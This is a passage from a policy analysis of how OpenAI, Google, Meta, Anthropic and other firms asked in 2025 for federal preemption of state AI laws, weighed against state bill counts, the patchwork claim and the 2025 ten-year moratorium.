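The October filing includes some terms for future federal regulation. Lehane wanted any new rules to set objectives instead of detailed designs, and to refer to technical standards that experts had agreed on. He also wanted legal protection for companies that followed recognised standards, and expiry dates for requirements. These terms describe how officials should write a rule, but they include no specific duty, such as testing a model before release. Lehane wrote that federal regulation "should not outpace consensus-based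 standards", which he called "still nascent". If Congress had followed this advice, preemption could have taken effect well before any binding federal rules existed.

Lehane also asked that sensitive technical data that companies shared with CAISI be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. He requested annual reports on CAISI's evaluations, which would have made some information public. But a company that partnered with CAISI instead of following a state's disclosure rules could have told the public less about its models while giving officials more information.

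### The case for the exchange

Federal agencies can do some safety work that states cannot. Lehane argued to Newsom in August that the most advanced reviews require sensitive information and national security expertise. A state can order a developer to check whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it may not be able to tell whether the developer used the right test. Federal weapons experts are much better placed to judge that, and they could also warn a company about threats it would not otherwise know about.

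It is also reasonable to object to one state making the rules for everyone, because developers usually train a model once for the whole country, so a strict state law on training can affect users everywhere. *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) argued that any regulation of models themselves should be federal. The lawyer Oliver Roberts defended OpenAI's request on similar grounds in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). He wrote that California could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country, and that eight Democratic members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047.

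Making the programme voluntary also has advantages. Officials could start it without waiting for Congress to agree on safety rules, and they could change the tests as methods improved. A voluntary programme needs some way to attract companies, and relief from state law is an obvious one. Only participants would receive that relief, so a developer would have to either cooperate with federal experts or comply with the states' rules. This is better for safety than abolishing those rules for all companies.

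Whether this would work depends on what counts as participation. If CAISI could withdraw the protection from a company that held back a model or ignored a serious finding, the company would have a strong reason to cooperate fully, and the public might be safer than under SB 1047. OpenAI did not propose giving CAISI that power in either filing. Without it, a company could perhaps submit one model, disregard the results and keep its protection from state law.

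### No national framework

Ball told Nguyen that OpenAI's proposal "confuses me a little bit". It was confusing, as Nguyen pointed out, because OpenAI wanted to displace state law without offering a national framework to replace it. Federal law then imposed almost no duties on frontier developers, and Trump had rescinded President Biden's order on AI. A company that accepted the exchange would therefore have lost its state safety duties without taking on federal ones.

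Ball's confusion is telling because he supported preemption. He and Rozenshtein had argued for it in 2024, and he later published his own plan for a federal law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. In remarks quoted in the California State Senate's *In The News*, he also described a bargain that AI companies might support, in which developers who adhered to technical standards would be shielded from most legal liability. OpenAI's proposal would only require companies to take part to receive protection. Ball went on to advise the White House on AI, and in June 2026 Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reported that he would lead a new team at OpenAI working on frontier policy.

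Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was much harsher, accusing OpenAI of seeking immunity from all liability and an end to AI requirements at every level of government. This overstates the request, since OpenAI limited preemption to participating companies and, on the more likely reading, to laws on frontier security. But he was right that the proposal would not have required developers to do anything. Mowshowitz also relayed a defence from another commentator, John Pressman, who pointed out that the administration had asked how America could take and keep the lead in AI. That helps explain why OpenAI wrote so much about China, though it could still have proposed some federal duties.

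OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment. The closest it came to a reply that month was Lehane's claim that federal review would be better than the states', but even an excellent review does little good if a company can decline it. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Senator Ted Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to Tech Policy Press' *Don't Trust Trump. Don't Trust Big Tech*. That is a good argument for a single set of rules, but OpenAI had not yet proposed one.

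In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called for a national framework based on recent state safety laws. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), says the framework includes evaluations for severe risks, independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety. Despite his contempt for the March 2025 filing, Mowshowitz thought this could be the minimum workable deal if the details were good.

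OpenAI had also become more relaxed about state legislation. In July, Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states could create a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirrored one another, although he still preferred a federal one. In September, he called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-deployment evaluations, and SB 1047 had contained versions of all three.

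## What Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic asked for in 2025

Google asked the White House for preemption on 13 March 2025, the same day as OpenAI, but with fewer conditions. Meta appears to have asked for it that month too. Anthropic did not. The published accounts of Amazon's and Microsoft's filings show no such request, although a Harvard study describes Amazon as favouring preemption.

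### Google's national framework

On the fifth page of its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", which it considered "properly a federal prerogative". The heading above this passage calls for federal legislation, so Google, like OpenAI, seems to have understood that only Congress could grant the request. Google did not name any state law or bill that it wanted preempted.

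Google wanted "a unified national framework for frontier AI models" that would protect national security and let innovation thrive, but it did not list any duties that the framework would contain. Its ideas about frontier safety come several pages later, in a part on international policy, and they are almost all voluntary:

- The Commerce Department and NIST would create "voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks", write guidelines on scaling and security, and help to build a private evaluation industry.
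- The administration would identify capabilities that could threaten national security and work with companies on protocols and safeguards.
- Policymakers would encourage developers to publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model, and technical reports. Google called these an industry norm already. It wanted the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help adversaries get around a model's protections.

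Google comes closest to proposing a duty for developers in a passage on liability. It said that where a government regulates high-risk systems, developers should give the businesses deploying their models the documentation they need to comply. This would not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or report accidents to the government, so Google's request belongs at level 4 on the scale.

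Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that Google was open to federal regulation if the rules focused on specific applications and did not hold developers responsible for misuse. Google contrasted autocorrect with AI in an emergency room and wanted regulators to build on the existing rules for each sector. But rules about AI in emergency rooms would not apply to a general-purpose model that can help someone make a biological weapon. For risks like that, Google proposed only voluntary evaluations.

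OpenAI wanted preemption for companies that cooperated with the government. Google did not make cooperation a condition, so every developer would have been exempt from the state laws, including any that refused to give NIST access to its models. Google did suggest one incentive to cooperate, "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on narrow tests and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. This would give a developer that wanted to sell abroad a good reason to take the American tests, though it could still decline them.

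It is unclear how much state law Google wanted to displace. In its executive summary, and in nearly the same words in a blog post about the filing, it asked the administration to preempt state laws "on frontier AI development". On page five, it referred instead to laws that "affect" frontier models, which are a much larger group. A state law that makes chatbots tell users they are not human has little to do with development, but it affects the frontier models behind many chatbots. Product liability law arguably affects them too, and Google did not exempt generally applicable laws. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) summarised the request as "pre-emption of state-level AI laws", without limiting it to frontier AI. Google probably meant the narrower version, since it used the word "frontier" every time, but a bill that copied page five would preempt more state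 law than one that copied the summary.

The scope of preemption affects people who want to sue. Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", an argument it had made to NTIA about open models and now extended to all models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* took this to mean that Google would not want to be responsible if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen. Google did accept that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be liable for that step, so a victim might still argue that Google had trained the model carelessly. But the victim would usually have to bring that claim under state law, and under the broader wording Congress might have preempted it.

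Google's views on safety had changed less than OpenAI's since 2024. It had already told NTIA that policymakers and developers should agree on which capabilities call for more testing, and it still wanted governments to agree on "risk thresholds" for frontier models. Its request to remove state laws was new. Google also asked for "a national approach to privacy" and complained that differing state rules created uncertainty for companies. Meyer read this as a request to preempt state privacy laws as well, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had openly sought in 2023.

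### Meta's complaint about state rules

Meta did not publicise its filing in March, but it gave a copy to Platformer, which reported that it was mostly a defence of open models. Meta argued that export controls on such models would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. It also wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use.

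Meta discussed state law on pages 11 and 12 of its filing. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study of the consultation (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), reports that Meta called for federal preemption to avoid an "unworkable regulatory environment" caused by differing state laws. The Future of Life Institute also lists Meta as a supporter of preemption that year. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports only that Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, and doesn't mention a request to override them.

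The words that Carvão and colleagues quote are only a complaint, which is level 1. If their description is right, Meta belongs at level 4, because none of these accounts mentions a binding safety duty that Meta would have accepted in exchange. Level 4 is more likely, because Carvão and colleagues cite the pages and Meta had already told NTIA in 2024 that federal legislation was needed to avoid fragmentation.

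Their quotations are not always exact. They quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm the entire export control regime". They also add a word to Google's preemption request. Neither mistake affects whether a company asked for preemption, but their description of Meta's request is weaker evidence than Meta's own words would be.

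### Amazon and Microsoft

Carvão and colleagues name Amazon with OpenAI and Meta as companies "favoring preemption and rapid deployment". The passages they quote from Amazon's filing support the claim about rapid deployment but not the one about preemption. They concern power lines, classified cloud services, cyber defence, and "risk-based governance practices" that Amazon wanted to develop with federal agencies. PYMNTS also lists no request from Amazon about state law. Amazon did want international standards to make regulation more compatible across borders, but this concerned other countries, not US states.

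The mismatch may have arisen because Carvão and colleagues attributed a group's view to Amazon. They put Amazon among the "accelerationists", who want rapid development with few rules, and several members of that group did ask for preemption. The filing belongs at level 0 unless it contains a request that neither account mentions.

Amazon could also rely on trade groups to make the argument, so it had less need to spend its own fifteen pages on state law. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) quotes an official of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, as saying that state lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away".

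Microsoft had not released its filing when Meyer compared the companies' positions. It had published only a blog post by its president about chip exports. According to later accounts, the filing was mostly about electricity, data, skills and public trust. Microsoft wanted the government to fund NIST properly because NIST's measurements and standards would make people more willing to adopt AI. It also supported laws against deepfake fraud.

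Carvão and colleagues write that both large and small technology companies oppose fragmentation and call for preemption. They quote no such statement from Microsoft, not even a complaint about differing state rules, so its filing scores 0 rather than 1. By their account, Microsoft preferred risk-based rules for each sector, grounded in existing law. Neither they nor PYMNTS mentions the licences for models with dangerous capabilities that Microsoft had suggested to NTIA a year earlier.

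### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic (2025) submitted its filing on 6 March, a week before Google and OpenAI. It did not ask for preemption or mention state AI laws, so it also scores 0. Its one request involving state governments was that federal officials work with them to make it easier to get permits for power plants and data centers.

Anthropic expected AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and most of its requests were about preparing the federal government for them. It wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks. To make this possible, it asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop tests with the intelligence and defence agencies, and give the testers access to classified computing facilities. It asked for tighter export controls,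 including on Nvidia's H20 chip, which the existing rules let companies sell to China. To prevent model theft, it proposed new security standards and asked that AI companies and the intelligence agencies regularly share threat intelligence. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, much wider use of AI in government, and better statistics on how AI was changing the economy.

Anthropic's filing goes further than Google's in one sentence. Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks". Carvão and colleagues summarise this as support for mandatory evaluations, though they also quote the condition. Anthropic thought the government first needed to be able to gather and judge the evidence. In the same passage, it reported "concerning improvements"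 in the ability of its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to support aspects of biological weapons development, but it did not say how much more evidence would be enough.

Even so, Anthropic was proposing a binding federal duty, and it did not ask Congress to stop states from demanding more. It asked for less on disclosure, where it wanted the administration to "encourage" companies to share how they test and secure their models. But in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step.

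Anthropic opposed the moratorium in Congress in 2025. In September, when it endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that it would prefer federal action on frontier safety to "a patchwork of state regulations". The Future of Life Institute treats this as a departure from Anthropic's earlier position. The change was smaller than that suggests, since a company can prefer a federal law without wanting Congress to override state ones, and Anthropic was supporting a state law at the time.

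### Investors and business associations

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argued that the market for AI models is national and involves interstate commerce, and concluded that the federal government "should take the lead" in promoting and regulating it. Taken literally, that wording is closer to level 2, because states could still add their own rules. Carvão and colleagues treat it as an argument for preemption, which would make it level 4. The firm wanted officials to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors", so the duties it had in mind would have fallen on people who misuse AI, not on developers.

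The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of another venture firm, explicitly asked for a federal policy that "sets a national standard and preempts state laws", arguing that a patchwork is especially hard on start-ups with few resources. That may be true of state laws on hiring tools or chatbots, but it is much less true of frontier safety laws, since a law like SB 1047 would have covered only models that few start-ups could afford to train.

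The Business Roundtable's published principles did not include preemption in 2023. By 2025, according to American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, it was urging the federal government to preempt the patchwork of state laws through a national AI framework. BSA, the software association, used milder language, warning about separate rules from "each regulatory agency and all 50 states." It wanted a single "harmonized" standard, which is level 2, judging by that wording.

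Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which mainly use AI and don't train frontier models, also asked for preemption, according to PYMNTS. Uber was worried about rules for low-risk uses such as pricing. JPMorgan wanted the existing federal banking regulators to oversee AI in banks, which would have left banks under binding federal rules. Some of the demand for preemption in 2025 therefore had nothing to do with laws like SB 1047.

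In October, officials asked only about federal rules, but TechNet (2025) also mentioned state laws. TechNet, a network of technology executives that represents Google among others, made a level 1 complaint that outdated federal rules "combined with fragmented state laws" were slowing the adoption of AI.

The ratings for Google and Anthropic come from their full filings, and the others from quotations and summaries.

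| Respondent | Date (2025) | Closest words to a request about state law | Binding federal duties proposed for frontier developers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13 March | "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models" | None | 4 |
| Meta | March | "unworkable regulatory environment" | None reported | Probably 4; 1 on the quoted words |
| Amazon | March | None reported | None reported | 0 |
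| Microsoft | March | None reported | None reported | 0 |
| Anthropic | 6 March | None | Required testing, if there is evidence of critical national security risks | 0 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | March | "the federal government should take the lead" | None reported | 2 or 4 |
| Business Roundtable | March | Preemption through a national AI framework, as American Action Forum describes it | None reported | 4 |
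| TechNet | October | "fragmented state laws" | None reported | 1 |
| Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic | October | – | – | Unchecked |

### The Harvard study of 10,068 comments

Carvão and colleagues closely read 45 responses to the consultation, including those of 16 large technology companies, four venture capital organisations, six industry associations, and 11 universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all 10,068 published comments.

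The model labeled each comment by type of respondent and assigned it up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationists, responsible AI advocates, open AI innovators, safety advocates, supporters of public interest AI, and national security hawks. It discarded 485 comments as frivolous, off-topic or too vague. After making a few corrections by hand, the researchers had 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society".

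Carvão and colleagues call preemption "a defining fault line" between industry and civil society. In their account, large companies wanted certainty and a national market, while venture capital firms wanted to make it easier for start-ups to compete. Civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote approvingly that state legislatures had begun to grapple with questions of fairness. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* also found that support for federal legislation ahead of a state patchwork was a recurring theme in the filings companies had published by mid-March.

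The study's other main finding about industry is that "advocacy for safety is largely absent", with Anthropic the notable exception. Platformer found a similar pattern when it counted uses of the word "safety", which appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's filings and never in Meta's. Anthropic used it only in connection with the AI Safety Institute.

The Anthropic example shows that the word count can mislead. Anthropic wrote at length about biological weapons and stolen models but framed them as national security issues, which Platformer compared to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. Other companies may have done the same on a smaller scale. Google, for instance, asked NIST to research how to make models harder to tamper with. The absence that Carvão and colleagues describe is more convincing if it refers to binding safety duties, which Google did not propose and Anthropic proposed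 only conditionally.

The study also uses "safety" loosely. Carvão and colleagues count Intel as a safety advocate because it promoted hardware that protects data and computations. Their instructions to the model define a safety advocate as someone who puts long-term and catastrophic risks first, and secure chips are at most a small part of addressing those risks.

To check the sorting, the researchers compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of respondent and about 85% on worldview. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but two models can agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers do not report how often human readers would choose the same labels. They also refined the instructions after the comparison and did not report a new agreement rate.

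Some of the instructions probably affected the results. The model had to label a commenter a national security hawk if the comment emphasised American leadership in international competition. The consultation had asked how to sustain American dominance in AI, so a company could get that label largely by answering the question. The model also counted every trade association as civil society, including those that represent technology companies. The figure of 9,318 therefore combines business lobbies with private citizens and civil rights groups, although the researchers separated these groups when they read filings by hand.

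None of the six labels records whether a respondent asked for preemption, which is a larger limitation for a history of the subject. An accelerationist might want Congress to override state laws, or might only want faster permits for power lines, as Amazon seems to have wanted. The study's findings about preemption come from the 45 responses that the researchers selected and read. Because they did not choose these at random, the findings cannot show how common the request was among all 10,068 responses.

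It also covers only one consultation, so it cannot show whether preemption requests became more common after 2023. To find out, someone would have to count the comments that asked for federal law to displace state AI law, both in this consultation and among those NTIA received in 2023.

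## Why the requests rose, and whether the patchwork exists

In March 2025, Google and OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption, which neither had raised with NTIA a year earlier. The most likely reasons are SB 1047, which passed California's legislature in 2024 before Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the presidential election a few weeks after the veto. The companies' own explanation, that state rules formed a patchwork, is weaker. When they wrote, no state had a law on severe risks from frontier models, and the first three states to pass one chose very similar rules.

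### More state bills, and one in particular

The number of state bills alone probably didn't prompt the requests, because it had already jumped in 2024, before the requests began. State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for its clients. Most legislatures had been sitting since January when the companies wrote to NTIA in March 2024, yet only Meta mentioned fragmented rules.

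SB 1047 fits the timing better. When the companies wrote to NTIA, the bill was only a month old and they could still ignore it. By August it was close to passing, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were urging California to leave the matter to the federal government or to follow federal policy. They made that argument before the election, so the new administration cannot have prompted it.

Newsom's veto removed the immediate threat, but he had promised to return to the subject, and OpenAI was still citing the bill in March 2025. OpenAI mostly wanted protection from laws that did not exist yet. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) accurately described the request as relief from state rules "if and when enacted". Bloomberg Government reported in August 2025 that the lobbying had continued after five states passed significant AI laws, with OpenAI, Meta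 and Google pressing both the White House and Congress.

### The new administration

If the election helped cause the requests, companies should have asked for preemption soon after it and offered to accept fewer federal duties in return than they once supported. OpenAI did both, publishing its Economic Blueprint between the election and the inauguration and proposing a voluntary programme where it had once proposed licences. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who took the White House consultation as a sign of "fewer constraints on tech companies". A company that expected the same had little reason to propose federal licensing.

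But OpenAI had stopped mentioning licences by March 2024, while President Biden was in office. In December 2024, the month before Trump's inauguration, a bipartisan House task force described preemption as "a tool that Congress could use", as Oliver Roberts notes in Bloomberg Government. The election probably persuaded companies that the request might succeed, but they had already begun to argue that states should stay out.

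In June 2026, under the same president, OpenAI proposed binding federal duties along with preemption, so a White House that disliked regulation was not enough to keep the company at level 4. The comparison is imperfect because the administration's approach had changed too. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

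### The wording of the consultation

In the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), officials complained of burdensome requirements, and perhaps the companies were simply responding to that complaint. But the only burden the officials identified was Biden's executive order on AI, which was a federal measure.

The other consultations are strong evidence against this explanation. OpenAI did not request preemption in 2023, when NTIA asked directly about uniform rules, but Lehane (2025) requested it in October, when the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked only about federal rules. OpenAI had also published its Blueprint before the March consultation opened. The wording may still help explain why the request was more prominent in March than in October.

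### What the companies wanted

SB 1047, the election and the consultation affected all the leading developers, so they cannot explain why Anthropic did not ask for preemption. Anthropic would have been subject to SB 1047, and it answered the same notice as OpenAI and Google. The difference must come from what the companies wanted. Anthropic asked for more federal testing in its filing, and later in 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53.

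Google's views on safety had barely changed since 2024, so the growing threat of state laws better explains its request than a change in those views. OpenAI's reasons are less clear. It moved from supporting licences in 2023 to supporting voluntary cooperation in 2024, and in August 2025 it asked California only for harmonisation. The Daily Herald reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill that requires yearly outside audits. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would also have required such audits.

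OpenAI has preferred a single set of rules since at least August 2024, but its willingness to accept binding duties seems to have fallen and then recovered. That drop therefore explains why OpenAI offered so little in exchange for preemption in 2025, but SB 1047 better explains why it wanted preemption at all.

### How many bills, and how many laws

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills. Lehane (2025) put it at "781 and counting", linking to a TechCrunch article. Two months later, Frazier and Thierer (2025) argued in *1,000 AI Bills* that Congress should act because states were introducing almost eight bills a day.

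The number of state AI bills kept growing. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives final figures for 2024 and 2025. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states for 2026 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted the laws states had enacted by the middle of 2026.

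| Year | AI-related bills introduced | AI-related laws enacted | Laws on severe risks from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 | Perhaps 30 to 40 | 0 |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 0 (Newsom vetoed SB 1047) |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144, or 159 by Brennen's count | 2 (California, New York) |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | 109 by 1 July, by Brennen's count | 1 by early July (Illinois) |

The 2023 figure for enacted laws is an estimate. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025, and subtracting MultiState's totals for 2024 and 2025 leaves between 33 and 41 for 2023. Brennen's total for 2026 was slightly below the 121 laws states had enacted by the same date in 2025, though legislators had introduced more bills in 2026.

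A count of bills is a poor measure of legal burden, mainly because most bills fail. The counts also include many bills that companies would not have to obey. MultiState's count includes bills on task forces, education budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and "right to compute" bills, which aim to limit regulation. It also counts some New York proposals twice, because legislators there introduce the same bill in both chambers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI, and found 210 that year, about 20 of which had passed.

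Copied bills also distort the count. By early 2025, legislators in nearly 20 states had taken up versions of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Dean Ball's *What's up with the States?* in Hyperdimensional. Those bills added about 20 to the total, but a company could have studied most of them together, and none became law that year. If they had all passed in the same form, there would have been more laws, but the rules would have been nearly as consistent.

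Ball supports preemption, so he had no motive to play down the problem. But he concluded that only "several dozen" of the roughly 1,000 bills introduced by that summer were real attempts to regulate. He knew of only two bills on frontier safety, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### From 1,136 bills to the ones a frontier developer must obey

Readers can use MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) to trace what became of most of 2025's bills. It stops at 21 November, so its totals are a little below the final ones.

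1. Legislators introduced 1,136 AI-related bills, and states enacted 136 of them.
2. Of those 136 laws, 110 placed no specific duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI. (A deployer is a business that uses an AI system in its work.) Among the 110 were 65 laws about deepfakes, most of which restrict the people who make or share them, and 19 about the government's own use of AI.
3. That leaves 26 laws. Sixteen of them mainly concern deployers, such as health insurers, landlords and food delivery platforms.
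4. The other ten place duties on developers. Six are narrow and deal with companion chatbots or with AI that poses as a therapist or nurse.
5. Of the last four, one from Texas forbids certain harmful uses of AI. Two from California stop defendants from blaming an AI system for acting on its own, and require platforms to check that the AI systems they host label their output. The fourth is SB 53, the only one about severe risks from frontier models.

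New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, which brought the year's total to two frontier safety laws.

A frontier developer may still have to obey more than two of the year's laws, depending on what it sells. OpenAI runs a consumer chatbot, so it also has to consider several states' chatbot rules. One is a New Hampshire law that makes operators of chat services liable for encouraging children to harm themselves or use drugs. MultiState lists that law under deployers, but a developer that runs its own chatbot is also a deployer. A generous count of the laws that apply to a company like OpenAI might reach about a dozen.

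Most of the dozen laws have nothing to do with frontier safety. Under the narrower reading of OpenAI's March request, Congress would have left these in place and preempted only laws like SB 53. Google's broader wording, which covered laws that "affect" frontier models, might have preempted many of the others too.

### Whether the laws differ

TechTarget quotes Google's complaint in March 2025 about "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Colorado had passed a law imposing duties on developers of high-risk systems, and California had several narrower AI laws. But no state had yet legislated on severe risks from frontier models, so a patchwork of such rules was only a possibility.

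Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law in July 2026, and law firms took nearly opposite views of how the three laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork". Two days after the governor signed the law, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three states as having created "what is essentially a national framework".

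Crowell & Moring's description is closer to the truth. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three laws share their scope, definitions and core duties, and suggests that the states coordinated. Illinois added the yearly audit, which means extra work, but complying with it does not violate California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, all three laws let developers meet some state duties by following federal standards that are roughly equivalent or stricter. If Congress passed a strong enough standard, some of the duplication would disappear without preemption.

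Before the laws took their final form, CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that the California and New York bills had similar aims but differed enough to raise many compliance questions. For example, New York's bill required developers to plan for risks from other people's use of their models. But CCIA opposed both bills, partly because they focused on large developers, so it would presumably have disliked a uniform version too.

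State laws form much more of a patchwork outside frontier safety. By Brennen's count, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. Most build on the 2025 laws in California and New York, but Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strict age checks and parental supervision. As a result, one chatbot may need different settings in different states. Engine argues that this inconsistency is a bigger problem for start-ups than any single rule. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes several patchworks, including one on algorithmic pricing.

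Hayden disputes that a patchwork exists. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had cited 1,200 bills and complained of fifty states going in fifty directions. Hayden found that only 33 of the 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or deployers, and that those 33 came from 12 states. This is a good answer to Sacks's number, but Hayden is less convincing in claiming that the laws reflect a national consensus, because states that share a concern about chatbots can still require different things of the companies that make them.

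### What compliance costs

Fortune (2026) reports that compliance cost one start-up, PerceptIn, more than $344,000 per deployment project, over twice what it spent on research and development. The company later went out of business.

The figure is weak evidence about state AI laws in general. It covers only one company, and the total doesn't separate the expense caused by differences between states from what a single national rule would have cost. It should carry little weight without an independent account of how the company calculated it. It also concerns deploying a product, so it is almost no evidence of what SB 53 costs a company that trains frontier models.

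Roberts gave a different figure, a "$227 million industry in AI governance". That is the size of a market, and companies may buy governance services for reasons unrelated to state law. It also cannot measure the cost of the 781 bills Roberts mentioned in the same sentence, because nobody had to comply with bills that were still pending.

Andreessen Horowitz argues on its website that the costs of state laws fall hardest on start-ups, while large companies can absorb them more easily. The firm has a financial interest here, but the argument is reasonable. It is weak against frontier safety laws, however, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act use thresholds that capture the largest developers, as Ball notes. He adds that developers write their own safety protocols, which no official has to approve. Writing and following such a protocol probably costs little compared with training a frontier model,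 though a large company could still find the reporting duties a nuisance.

### Large states and uncertainty

The companies' best reply is that the number of laws hardly matters if one large state can set the rules for everyone, as Roberts argued of California. Congressional Republicans have also argued that Democrats in California and Colorado could dictate a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025).

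This is a serious objection to letting states regulate frontier models, because people elsewhere cannot vote for California's legislators. But it is hard to combine with the complaint about a patchwork. If California sets the practice for the whole country, companies face one standard rather than fifty. The companies' objection to states making national policy also seems to depend a good deal on what the policy is, since some of the industry came to like having states set a national standard. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

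They can also argue that uncertainty is costly before any law passes. Roberts writes that AI development needs long-term investment, which doubt about state rules discourages. A developer planning its next model has to guess which laws will apply when it is ready. A prudent company would have started preparing for SB 1047 before the veto. In Colorado, legislators passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it to June 2026, and then cut it back substantially. A company that prepared early may have spent money on duties that never took effect, and a count of enacted laws would miss that expense.

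States can also tighten their laws. Ball warned that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would make it easy for later legislatures to turn light rules into heavier ones. Illinois added its audit requirement less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. Ball's concern is a better argument for early preemption than the number of bills, since a developer can reasonably expect the next state to require a little more.

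Neither argument requires Congress to remove state rules without replacing them. A federal safety standard that overrode state frontier laws would also give companies a single rule and make planning easier. Preemption without a federal standard could prolong the uncertainty, because people would dispute which state laws it covered. MultiState expected most state AI laws to be borderline cases that the courts would have to settle.

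## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for federal preemption ten weeks earlier. Senators rewrote the moratorium several times to fit Senate budget rules, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Some of the companies lobbied for the moratorium, but little evidence connects it to their filings, and it covered far more state law than OpenAI or Google had clearly asked Congress to displace.

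### What the House passed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its first draft late on Sunday 11 May and debated it two days later, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). Before the full House voted, the drafters limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and let states keep enforcing AI laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP. The House then passed the bill by 215 votes to 214.

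The text that the U.S. House of Representatives approved would have barred state and local governments, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have covered both existing and new laws. States could still have passed AI laws, but could not have enforced them until 2035.

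The bill's definitions were broad. An AI system was any tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences or replaces a human decision. That definition fits ordinary credit scores, which lenders used long before frontier models existed.

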